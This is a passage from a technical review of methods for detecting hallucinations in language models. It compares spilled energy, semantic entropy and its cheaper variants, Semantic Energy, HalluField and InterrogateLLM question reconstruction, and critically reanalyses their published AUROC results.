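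Spilled energy separated the correct solutions from the incorrect ones in all three versions and for every model. It also did better than raw logits, especially with the smallest offsets, from 1 to 10. These are a demanding test in one respect, because they usually change only the last digit or two of a very long number.

The wrong digits, however, came from a random number generator. A model that can do the addition will give such a digit a low probability, so surprisal alone might well flag it. Planted errors reveal little about the mistakes a model makes itself, because it has often given those wrong digits a high probability. On a benchmark of maths problems, where the Llama and Mistral models wrote their own answers, spilled energy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, which is useful but far from the clean separation in the sums.

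The worked examples in the paper's appendix have a similar limitation. The successes include the answers that the largest mammal is the house cat and that Pablo Escobar painted the Mona Lisa, which a current model is unlikely to produce unprompted. The failures include Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the moon and AB positive as the universal donor blood type, both of which are easy to confuse with the right answer. A handful of examples can't establish a pattern, and some of the successes, such as naming the Indian Ocean as the largest ocean, are also plausible mistakes. Minut and colleagues say that it is hard to predict where the method will work, but that it seems more reliable on factual knowledge than on reasoning and numbers.

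### Results on nine benchmarks

The main experiments used the models' own answers to nine sets of questions. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from more than one source. HotpotQA-WC is the same task with the passages supplied. Movies has questions about films, and Math has maths problems. In IMDB the model judges whether a film review is positive, and in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Winobias and Winogrande test whether the model can work out who or what a word refers to. The table gives the AUROC of spilled energy with minimum pooling.

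| Benchmark | Llama 3 | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| HotpotQA-WC | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Movies | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Math | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| IMDB | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Winobias | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
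| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |

On the trivia, HotpotQA and film questions, the scores for the two instruction-tuned models are all 0.86 or higher. These tasks are the closest to what most people mean by hallucination. On IMDB, Winobias and Winogrande, most of the scores are close to 0.5, and a few are below it. Few individual tasks therefore score near the averages of 0.73 and 0.78.

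Minut and colleagues argue that this variation is not a weakness, because a method without training naturally depends on how each model behaves in each domain. That may explain the variation, but someone with a new task and no labelled answers still can't tell whether the detector will work as it does on TriviaQA or as it does on Winogrande.

The highest score is also somewhat suspect. Base Llama 3 got 0.9997 on MNLI, while its instruction-tuned version got 0.74. Gemma 3 4B Instruct, one of two further models in the paper, got 0.997 on the same task, and its plain energy score reached 1.00. Near-perfect scores could mean that these models' errors differ superficially from their correct answers, for example because most of the errors use the same label. The paper doesn't investigate this.

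Much of the case for spilled energy rests on a comparison with probes, which average 0.642 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.656 for Mistral Instruct. The paper describes these as results for probes trained on other datasets, but the averages also include the probe trained on each dataset itself. Excluding those probes lowers the averages to 0.614 and 0.628, which widens spilled energy's lead. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset average 0.864 and 0.873, well above spilled energy. For Llama 3 Instruct, spilled energy beats the dataset's own probe on only four of the nine tasks: TriviaQA, Movies and both versions of HotpotQA. Someone with labelled answers from their task would usually do better to train a probe. Spilled energy has the advantage when there are no such labels, because probes transfer badly to other datasets.

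### How strong the simpler baselines are

Spilled energy's advantage over raw logits is less certain. The main results table reports minimum pooling for spilled energy but only maximum pooling for logits. With those settings, spilled energy scores 0.687 on base Llama 3 and logits score 0.569. An appendix table includes logits with minimum pooling for the same model, and they score 0.726, so the simplest baseline beats the new method when both use the same pooling. The gap between the two also varies widely by task. Logits score 0.999 on Movies, compared with 0.62 for spilled energy, but only 0.43 on Math, where spilled energy scores 0.74.

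The IMDB results suggest that the choice of pooling changed the direction of the score as well as which token counted. If an answer is a single token, its minimum and maximum are equal, so both should give the same AUROC. On IMDB, however, the two AUROCs for the energy score add up to 1 for every model, for example 0.14 and 0.86 for Llama 3 Instruct. This would happen if low values counted as suspect under one pooling rule and high values under the other.

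With maximum pooling, the raw logits of Mistral Instruct scored 0.22 on IMDB. Reversing their direction would raise the score to 0.78, above the 0.60 for spilled energy. Minut and colleagues report minimum-pooled logits only for base Llama 3, so the overall comparison for the other models is unknown.

The plain energy score also sometimes beats spilled energy. For base Mistral it averages 0.772 with minimum pooling, against 0.739 for spilled energy, and for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 Instruct it averages 0.728 with maximum pooling, against 0.687. These results are much better than most of Chatterjee and colleagues' results for the energy score. One likely reason is that Minut and colleagues measure the score only at the answer, after the model has chosen the answer token.

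Spilled energy does work more consistently across models. With the same pooling rule for all six models, it averaged at least 0.68 on each. The better rule for the energy score varied by model, and the wrong one could lower the average sharply. For the small Gemma model, switching from the maximum to the minimum lowered it from 0.728 to 0.496. A user without labelled answers wouldn't know which rule to pick. Minut and colleagues also tried multiplying spilled energy by the size of the energy score, but this did no better than spilled energy alone on any of the six models.

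They also report that instruction tuning improves detection with spilled energy and worsens it with raw logits. Spilled energy does improve in both model families whose base version was also tested, with the average rising from 0.687 to 0.732 for Llama 3 and from 0.739 to 0.775 for Mistral. Raw logits get worse only for Llama 3, where the average falls from 0.569 to 0.546. For Mistral it rises from 0.495 to 0.634, a larger gain than that of spilled energy.

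All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that need only one pass through the model, using ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, but does not include spilled energy among its baselines.

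## Disagreement in meaning across sampled answers

Another way to detect hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures how much their meanings differ. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings spread out. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023. The best-known version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on a wider range of models and questions.

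They wanted to detect confabulations, meaning arbitrary errors. In one of their examples, a model is asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, excluding the least likely tokens. A program then grouped the answers by meaning, because counting different strings would overstate the disagreement. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all give the same answer.

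Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A second language model checks this, and its input includes the question because an answer like "Paris" doesn't assert anything on its own. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

It then computes the entropy over the groups:

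$$SE = -\sum_k p(C_k) \ln p(C_k)$$

Here $p(C_k)$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $C_k$. The simplest estimate is the share of the sampled answers in that group. Suppose ten answers to the South Pole question split into seven for Amundsen, two for Scott and one for Shackleton. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural).

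| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

The even split scores lower than the 7–2–1 split, even though at most half of its answers can be right if the question has only one correct answer. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are, which is not quite the same as the chance that a given answer is wrong. It also gives a single score to the whole question, so with a 7–2–1 split, a user who got "Amundsen" and one who got "Shackleton" would see the same warning.

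The main version in the *Nature* paper estimates $p(C_k)$ from the model's token probabilities instead of counting answers. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. To avoid penalising long answers, it uses the average log-probability per token, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues say has little theoretical justification. Counting answers worked about as well in their tests and requires only the text of the answers.

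### The *Nature* experiments

The tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2023, so the results describe older models and may not apply to current ones. The questions came from five datasets on trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and school maths, with 400 test questions from each. The models had to answer in one sentence. They got no passages to read, because with passages they made too few mistakes to study.

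For each question, the researchers also generated one answer at a low temperature of 0.1 and checked it against a reference answer. The AUROC shows how well the entropy of the ten sampled answers predicted whether this separate answer was wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own answers and measures the probability it assigns to the best one being true, reached 0.698. A probe trained on the final hidden state reached 0.687 and did worse on datasets it had not been trained on.

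Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors. They argued that a probe can in principle also catch errors a model makes consistently, yet it performed worse than a method that can't. This result is suggestive, but a probe trained on 400 examples per dataset may do badly for other reasons.

Long texts need more preparation because they contain many claims, and two biographies of the same person can differ only because they cover different parts of a life. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, and they labelled 150 of the claims it made as true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged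 over the questions. This method had a higher AUROC than both asking the model directly whether the claim was true and an adapted version of P(True).

### Deciding which answers match

The score depends heavily on the grouping. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Ten answers split evenly between the two forms would score 0.69, the same as an even split between Amundsen and Scott.

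*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) changed only the rule for judging whether two answers are equivalent, and this raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of model and dataset. That gain of nearly 12 points exceeds the 10-point gap between semantic entropy and ungrouped entropy in the *Nature* paper.

Other researchers have replaced the entailment judge with *embeddings*, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) proposes one such method and also reports results for the original method on Falcon 7B Instruct, one of the models in the *Nature* paper. The original method's AUROC averaged 0.74 over the same five datasets, ranging from 0.67 on SQuAD to 0.83 on BioASQ, the life-science questions. Farquhar and colleagues found somewhat higher averages, 0.78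 to 0.81, for every model family and size.

Even if sampled answers were grouped perfectly by meaning, some disagreements would not be errors. A model asked how many people sit on a criminal jury could correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the country or court.

### Cheaper estimates

Sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them by meaning adds calls to a language model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) showed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that a probe can estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state. To build the probe, they had the model answer each question once by greedy decoding and stored the hidden state at a chosen layer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cut-off that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. Finally, they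 fitted a logistic regression across many questions to predict the label from the hidden state.

Training doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so any suitable set of questions will do. Kossen and colleagues took the hidden state from either the end of the question or the end of the answer. Using the end of the question works before the model has written anything, which suggests that the hidden state already reflects how much the answers would vary. On new datasets, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness. However, they did not match full sampling, and they must inherit its mistakes. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the training label for that question is "low".

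Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, kept the sampling but used fewer answers. The ordinary estimate treats the observed shares as exact, so it reports zero entropy after two matching answers as confidently as after twenty. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior belief about the possible meanings and updates it with each answer. In its basic form, the expected entropy is

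$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(1 + \alpha + c_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $K$ the number of possible meanings and $c_j$ the number of answers with meaning $j$. The prior works like $\alpha$ imaginary answers for each meaning, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With three possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, five matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.63 nats, and ten matching answers give 0.47. The ordinary estimate is zero in both cases.

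The full method learns from a small training set which values of $K$ are plausible. It also uses the model's probabilities, since a meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined. If the answer "Amundsen" has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05 and the entropy must be low, so the estimate is useful even after one answer. Sampling continues until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more answers. On average, Ciosek and colleagues' method needed 41% fewer answers than Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

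Sampling several answers may be unnecessary. *The First Token Knows* (2026) computed a confidence score from the first token of one answer and compared it with agreement in meaning among sampled answers. The one-answer score did at least as well in all six settings, and combining the two measures raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average.

### Comparing the answers with the prompt

Semantic entropy compares answers only with each other. Measures of *semantic divergence* compare them with the prompt or with supplied documents to detect unfaithfulness. For systems that retrieve documents before answering, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) defines divergence as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the answer and that of any document. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) compares the answer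 with the question, using a weighted sum of four distances in which cosine distance has a weight of 40%.

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a summary saying the US regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine would probably have an embedding close to that of an article saying it approved the vaccine. "The Semantic Illusion" also defines a score that should detect such contradictions better. For each sentence of the answer, an entailment model estimates how likely each document is to entail it, and the score is 1 minus the result for the worst-supported sentence.

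Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, developed a more elaborate method. It rewrites the prompt in ten ways and samples four answers to each version. It then embeds every sentence from the prompts and answers and clusters them all together into shared topics. The final score is

$$S_H = \frac{0.7\,D_{JS} + 0.3\,W}{H(P)}$$

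$D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the mix of topics differs between prompts and answers, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no overlap. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the answers' sentence embeddings would have to move to match those of the prompts. Dividing by $H(P)$, the entropy of the prompts' topics, is meant to adjust for how complex the prompts are. A higher score is supposed to indicate a higher risk of hallucination.

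Halperin tried this on seven prompts, all with GPT-4o, in two sets.

| Set | Prompt | $S_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed facts about the Hubble telescope | 0.29 |
| A | An interpretation of *Hamlet* | 0.33 |
| A | An invented ethical dilemma about advanced AI | 0.59 |
| B | Short summary about the Hubble telescope | 0.19 |
| B | Forecast of AI trends | 0.16 |
| B | Comparison of Keynes and Hayek | 0.14 |
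| B | An invented link between quantum physics and Baroque music | 0.11 |

In set A the score rises with the creative freedom the prompt allows, so it responds to the type of task. But an invented story isn't a hallucination if the user asked for one. The last prompt in set B was the only one Halperin designed to force a hallucination, and it got the lowest score of all. GPT-4o apparently gave the same stock response however the prompt was worded. Halperin concluded that the method measures stability rather than factual correctness.

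The study didn't label any answers as right or wrong, so it has no AUROC or error rate. It also didn't find a threshold that works across prompts. Halperin classifies the short Hubble summary as unstable with a score of 0.19, but the *Hamlet* answers as stable with 0.33. Halperin acknowledges that users would have to calibrate the method on labelled examples from their own field, and leaves a large test on standard benchmarks to future work.

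Halperin also criticises semantic entropy, which in these tests was high for the three ordinary prompts of set B even though nothing suggested that the answers were false. This is a fair warning about long answers, which can vary for good reasons. But the calculation pooled all the sentences of an answer, whereas Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into claims to avoid this problem.

### The same wrong answer every time

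If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, perhaps because it learned a misconception from its training data, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks as reliable as a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such cases from the errors they aimed to detect and warned that their method doesn't guarantee factuality.

Wrong answers on which all of a model's samples agree seem to be common. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions where the sampled answers were unanimous. For Qwen3-8B, 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on CSQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, and 25% were wrong on TriviaQA. For Baidu's larger ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

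*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on seven datasets. When a model got a question wrong, all its answers fell into one group in 39% to 99% of cases. The share was lowest on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and highest on a set of financial summaries. The table shows the AUROC of three of the paper's detectors on answers from GPT-5.4.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded entropy | TopK |
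|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (finance and law) | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long texts | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy is close to guessing on four of the seven datasets, partly because of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, without checking entailment, so two answers that differ in one digit of a date or an amount can easily end up in the same group. The graded entropy in the table uses the same embeddings but works with the degree of similarity instead of forming groups. It reached 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, so the answers there must have varied in ways that the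 grouping missed. Grading made little difference on the AA-Omniscience questions. This is consistent with the model repeating its errors, but the embeddings may also be too coarse to distinguish a wrong year from the right one.

TopK uses token probabilities instead of meanings. It normally combines the model's uncertainty about each token with the variation in its confidence across the ten answers. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate token at each step, so TopK could use only the variation in confidence. This variation can help detect wrong answers even when all the answers agree, but not reliably. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers in a single group had a lower TopK score than the typical correct one. An uninformative score would give about 50%.

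The datasets are small, with at most 200 questions and only 30 on long texts. However, *BEACON* (2026) also found a low score for semantic entropy on another benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combines 31 features, including semantic entropy.

Raising the temperature makes answers vary more, but it doesn't reliably expose errors. Pawar and colleagues tested classifiers that combined disagreement in meaning with token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the classifiers' average AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.634 to 0.706 but lowered it on AmbigQA from 0.700 to 0.461. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes pooling answers from several models. An error that only one model makes would then show up as disagreement, but a misconception that all the models share would not.

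### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues designed *Semantic Energy* for the case in which all the answers agree. It samples and groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy, but then replaces their probabilities with logits. (*The Energy of Falsehood* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated score computed with a diffusion model.) The score for a group $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

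where $n$ is the total number of sampled answers, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. In words, the method averages the logits in each answer, adds up these averages over the group, divides by the number of samples and flips the sign. Every answer gets the score of its group, and a lower score means more confidence.

If all five sampled answers match in meaning and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If their average logit is 14, the score is −14. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. But if only three of the five answers match, with an average logit of 20, their group scores −12. The score therefore combines the group's size with its average logit, and nothing in the derivation shows that it weights the two correctly.

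This mixing is fragile because adding a constant to all the logits leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. The next table shows what happens if every logit is 30 lower.

| Answers | Score | Score with all logits 30 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five match, average logit 20 | −20 | 10 |
| Five of five match, average logit 14 | −14 | 16 |
| Three of five match, average logit 20 | −12 | 6 |

The model behaves identically in both columns, but the answer it was divided on is rated the most suspect in the first and the most trusted in the second. Anyone applying the method to a new model should at least check that the model's chosen tokens usually have positive logits.

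Ma and colleagues tested two models on two datasets. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, as they do.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 |

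Over all questions, Semantic Energy improved on semantic entropy by 2.8 to 5.9 points. Where the answers were unanimous, semantic entropy stayed at 50 because it gave every question the same score, while Semantic Energy reached between 58.9 and 66.7. The improvement is consistent, but Semantic Energy is still a weak detector. Over all questions, a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts between 64% and 75% of the wrong ones.

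The unanimous cases were also an easy test, because the disagreement score is constant there and any score that varies between questions and has some relation to correctness will beat it. The obvious alternative is the average log-probability of the same answers, which is available for more models. The paper's main comparisons don't include it, so they don't show that logits are better than probabilities here.

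### The constant normaliser

Ma and colleagues use the physics formula behind energy-based models to justify averaging the logits. They define the formula's normaliser at each step, $Z_t$, as a sum over every next token that is possible in the real world, including those outside the model's vocabulary. They assume that $Z_t$ is the same at every step. If it is, a lower average energy always means a higher probability per token, so the logits can stand in for probabilities. But they also describe the set of real-world tokens as infinite and intractable, so nobody can check whether the sum is constant.

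The corresponding sum over the model's own vocabulary can be computed, and it does vary. Its logarithm is the log-sum-exp, $L_t$. A token's logit is its log-probability plus $L_t$. If $L_t$ were constant, averaging logits would rank unanimous answers in the same order as averaging log-probabilities, and Semantic Energy would have no advantage on them. Anything that the logits add must therefore come from variation in $L_t$, which ordinary training barely controls. Rajwal and colleagues' mixed results with $L_t$ are a reason not to assume that it will help in general.

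*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a study of instability in models' reasoning, removes the arbitrary constant by subtracting the average logit at each step before comparing logits. Semantic Energy could do the same, but its score would then depend only on the probabilities. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly equivalent to energy and resemble it only because of how networks are initialised and regularised. They suggest that the training loss may have to change.

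Semantic Energy appears to lack independent tests. Pawar and colleagues describe the method but leave it out of their comparison, noting that it needs access to a model's internals.

### Measuring how answers change with temperature

*HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the limits of semantic entropy. It asks a model a question at its normal temperature and again at several higher ones, and measures how much the model's token probabilities change. It borrows terms from thermodynamics, but its "free energy" is the total surprisal of an answer and is unrelated to the log-sum-exp. Its "entropy" measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, added up over the answer.

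Vu and colleagues reason that a correct answer starts with low energy, so raising the model's temperature increases the energy a lot, while a hallucinated answer already has high energy and changes less. Their score adds up the changes in energy and entropy over all the temperatures, using weights they chose heuristically. A combined version, HalluFieldSE, adds twice the semantic entropy. But by their explanation, hallucination is indicated by a small change and a high semantic entropy, so the two terms should have opposite signs. Either the explanation or the formula seems to have the wrong sign.

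The comparison covers nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four of the datasets from the *Nature* paper. Averaged over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, HalluField has an AUROC of 0.776 and semantic entropy 0.779. HalluField does better in 14 combinations, worse in 18, and ties in four. Its largest lead is on the life-science questions with Mistral 7B Instruct (0.78 against 0.68), and its largest deficit is on the same questions with Llama 2 13B Chat (0.63 against 0.73). HalluFieldSE averages 0.798, about 0.02 more than semantic entropy alone.

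HalluField's clearer advantage is speed. Once the model has generated the answers, HalluField takes about a ten-thousandth of a second per question, while grouping the answers by meaning took around 41 seconds in Vu and colleagues' set-up. But the model still has to generate answers at every temperature, and HalluFieldSE also needs the slow grouping.

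## Reconstructing the question from the answer

If an answer fits its question, a reader should be able to work out the question from the answer alone. A cast list with Robin Williams, Kirsten Dunst and Bonnie Hunt points to the film *Jumanji*, while a list of unrelated actors points to some other film or to none. Some detectors therefore have a model guess the question from the answer, then measure how far the guess is from the original. Unlike methods that measure disagreement between sampled answers, this one compares an answer with its question. It needs only text, so it also works on closed models.

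### An idea from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation used reconstruction years earlier to check whether a translation was complete. Systems at the time often skipped some words and translated others twice. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, added a component that rebuilds the Chinese source sentence, word by word, from the hidden states behind the English translation. They scored each candidate translation by

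$$\log P(y \mid x) + \log R(x \mid s)$$

where $x$ is the source, $y$ the translation and $s$ the hidden states. $P$ is the probability of the translation, and $R$ is the probability of recovering the exact source.

Scoring translations by probability alone favours short ones, because every added word lowers the probability. When the original system kept 100 candidates instead of 10, its average translation shrank from 30 words to 18. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 35.5 to 25.8. With reconstruction, the same change raised BLEU from 36.3 to 37.4. Two evaluators rated translations of 200 sentences. The reconstruction score correlated with their ratings at about 0.5 for adequacy (how much of the source's content the translation conveys) and about 0.3 for fluency.

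Reconstruction is a less natural test for answers than for translations. A good translation contains everything in the source, so a failed reconstruction is direct evidence of a fault, but a good answer doesn't have to contain its question. Reconstruction can also be too easy. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that when a network rebuilds a sentence from hidden states, it can simply store a copy of the source there, so the paper rebuilds the source from the finished translation instead. An answer that repeats the words of its question makes reconstruction too easy in much the same way.

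### InterrogateLLM step by step

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, applied the idea to question answering. Their method assumes a few-shot prompt, which puts some example questions and answers before the real question:

$$q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, Q$$

The model continues this text with an answer $A$. The method then reverses each example pair and puts the new answer at the end:

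$$a_1, q_1, \dots, a_n, q_n, A$$

A model continues the reversed text with a question. This model may be the one that wrote the answer, a different one, or each of several models in turn. The examples show the form of the question, so when the question is about a film, the model mostly has to fill in a title and a year.

Each model does this five times, at temperatures that rise from its default of 0.6 to 0.92 so that the guesses vary. An embedding model, OpenAI's ada-002, turns the original question and the $N$ rebuilt ones into vectors, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

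$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(Q), E(\hat{Q}_i)\big)$$

The method flags the answer if $s$ is below 0.91. Similarities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.86 and 0.80 average 0.92, so the answer would pass even though two of the guesses scored below 0.91. Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate set of similar and dissimilar sentence pairs.

The InterrogateLLM experiments used GPT-3 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all of which are now old. The models had to name the cast of 3,000 films, give the author and publication year of 3,000 books, and name the capitals of 181 countries. The table gives the AUROC of InterrogateLLM and two alternatives. One is SelfCheckGPT, which samples further answers and uses a language model to check whether they support the original one. The other, in the last column, is the cosine similarity between question and answer,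 with no reconstruction.

| Task and answering model | Same model rebuilds | All three rebuild | SelfCheckGPT | Plain similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.709 |
| Films, Llama 2 7B | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Films, Llama 2 13B | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Books, GPT-3 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.530 |
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.641 |
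| Books, Llama 2 13B | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 | 0.600 |
| Capitals, Llama 2 7B | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Capitals, Llama 2 13B | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.934 | 0.966 |

GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, so AUROC can't be computed there. When the same model answered and reconstructed the question, InterrogateLLM had a higher AUROC than SelfCheckGPT in six of the other eight model-dataset pairs, but its average lead across all eight was only 0.015. When all three models reconstructed the question, the average lead was 0.038. On capitals, directly comparing the embeddings of the question and answer worked almost as well as reconstruction, probably because the embedding model already places countries close to their capitals.

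The method requires five extra generations per answer with one model and fifteen with three, plus the embeddings. Semantic entropy needs a similar number of samples and then groups them by meaning. Much of the benefit comes from the first reconstruction. At a constant temperature, one reconstruction per model gave an average AUROC of 0.78 on films, and five gave 0.80.

### Later comparisons

Independent tests of InterrogateLLM gave mixed results. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which are often indirect and have short answers. InterrogateLLM's F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers caught, was 0.427, against 0.651 for SelfCheckGPT. On a second set, of science, maths and general-knowledge questions, the paper's stated average margin implies about 0.68 for InterrogateLLM,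 level with SelfCheckGPT. A different threshold might have improved the result on the quiz clues. The short answers may also have lowered the score, because one answer can fit very many clues, which makes the original clue hard to reconstruct.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for InterrogateLLM on eight newer open models and seven benchmarks, including maths, coding and agent tasks. InterrogateLLM averaged between 0.71 and 0.74 AUROC, depending on the model, and was the best of the six methods that need no training. It beat semantic entropy on every model, but by at most 0.022. CHORD itself, a detector that learns from other models' hidden states and labelled answers, reached about 0.79 to 0.83.

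Deng and colleagues counted explicit abstentions as truthful. "I don't know" contains no clue to its question, so InterrogateLLM would tend to flag it as a hallucination, which may have lowered the method's score.

### A wrong answer that leads back, and a right one that doesn't

Suppose a user asks "When was Roald Amundsen born?" and the model replies "Roald Amundsen was born in 1882." The right year is 1872. A model that sees only this reply will almost certainly write the original question word for word, because the name and the verb are enough to rebuild it. The similarity is then 1 on every attempt, and the wrong answer passes. The correct reply would get the same score, so no threshold could separate the two.

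Reconstruction therefore depends heavily on the format of the answer. In Yehuda and colleagues' examples, the answers about capitals read "The capital is Paris", without the country, so the model has to infer France from Paris. If the answer were "The capital of France is Lyon", the model could easily rebuild the question even though the answer is wrong. Errors in long answers can also go undetected. Yehuda and colleagues found that the model could still identify the right film from a cast list with one extra actor.

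Short answers can cause the opposite failure, in which the detector flags a correct answer. Suppose a model is asked what year people first walked on the Moon and correctly answers "1969". The rebuilt questions may instead be about Woodstock or Concorde's first flight, which happened the same year. If their average similarity to the original question is 0.80, the detector flags the answer. The wrong answer "1968" would probably score about the same. The problem is worse for "yes", which is the correct answer to about half of all yes-or-no questions.

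*Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 16 models could write a question for a given answer. When the answers were whole numbers from 100 to 999, many of the models were much worse at this than at answering questions, some by more than 80 percentage points in accuracy. For the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote a question about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. When the answers were names or other text, the models were usually slightly better at writing questions than at answering them.

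Balepur and colleagues' test accepted any valid question, whereas InterrogateLLM requires the reconstructed question to match the original. For the answer "triangle", their test would accept a question about the shape used to rack the balls in eight-ball pool. If the original question asked for the name of a three-sided polygon, InterrogateLLM would count this valid reconstruction against a correct answer.

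### Relevance and specificity

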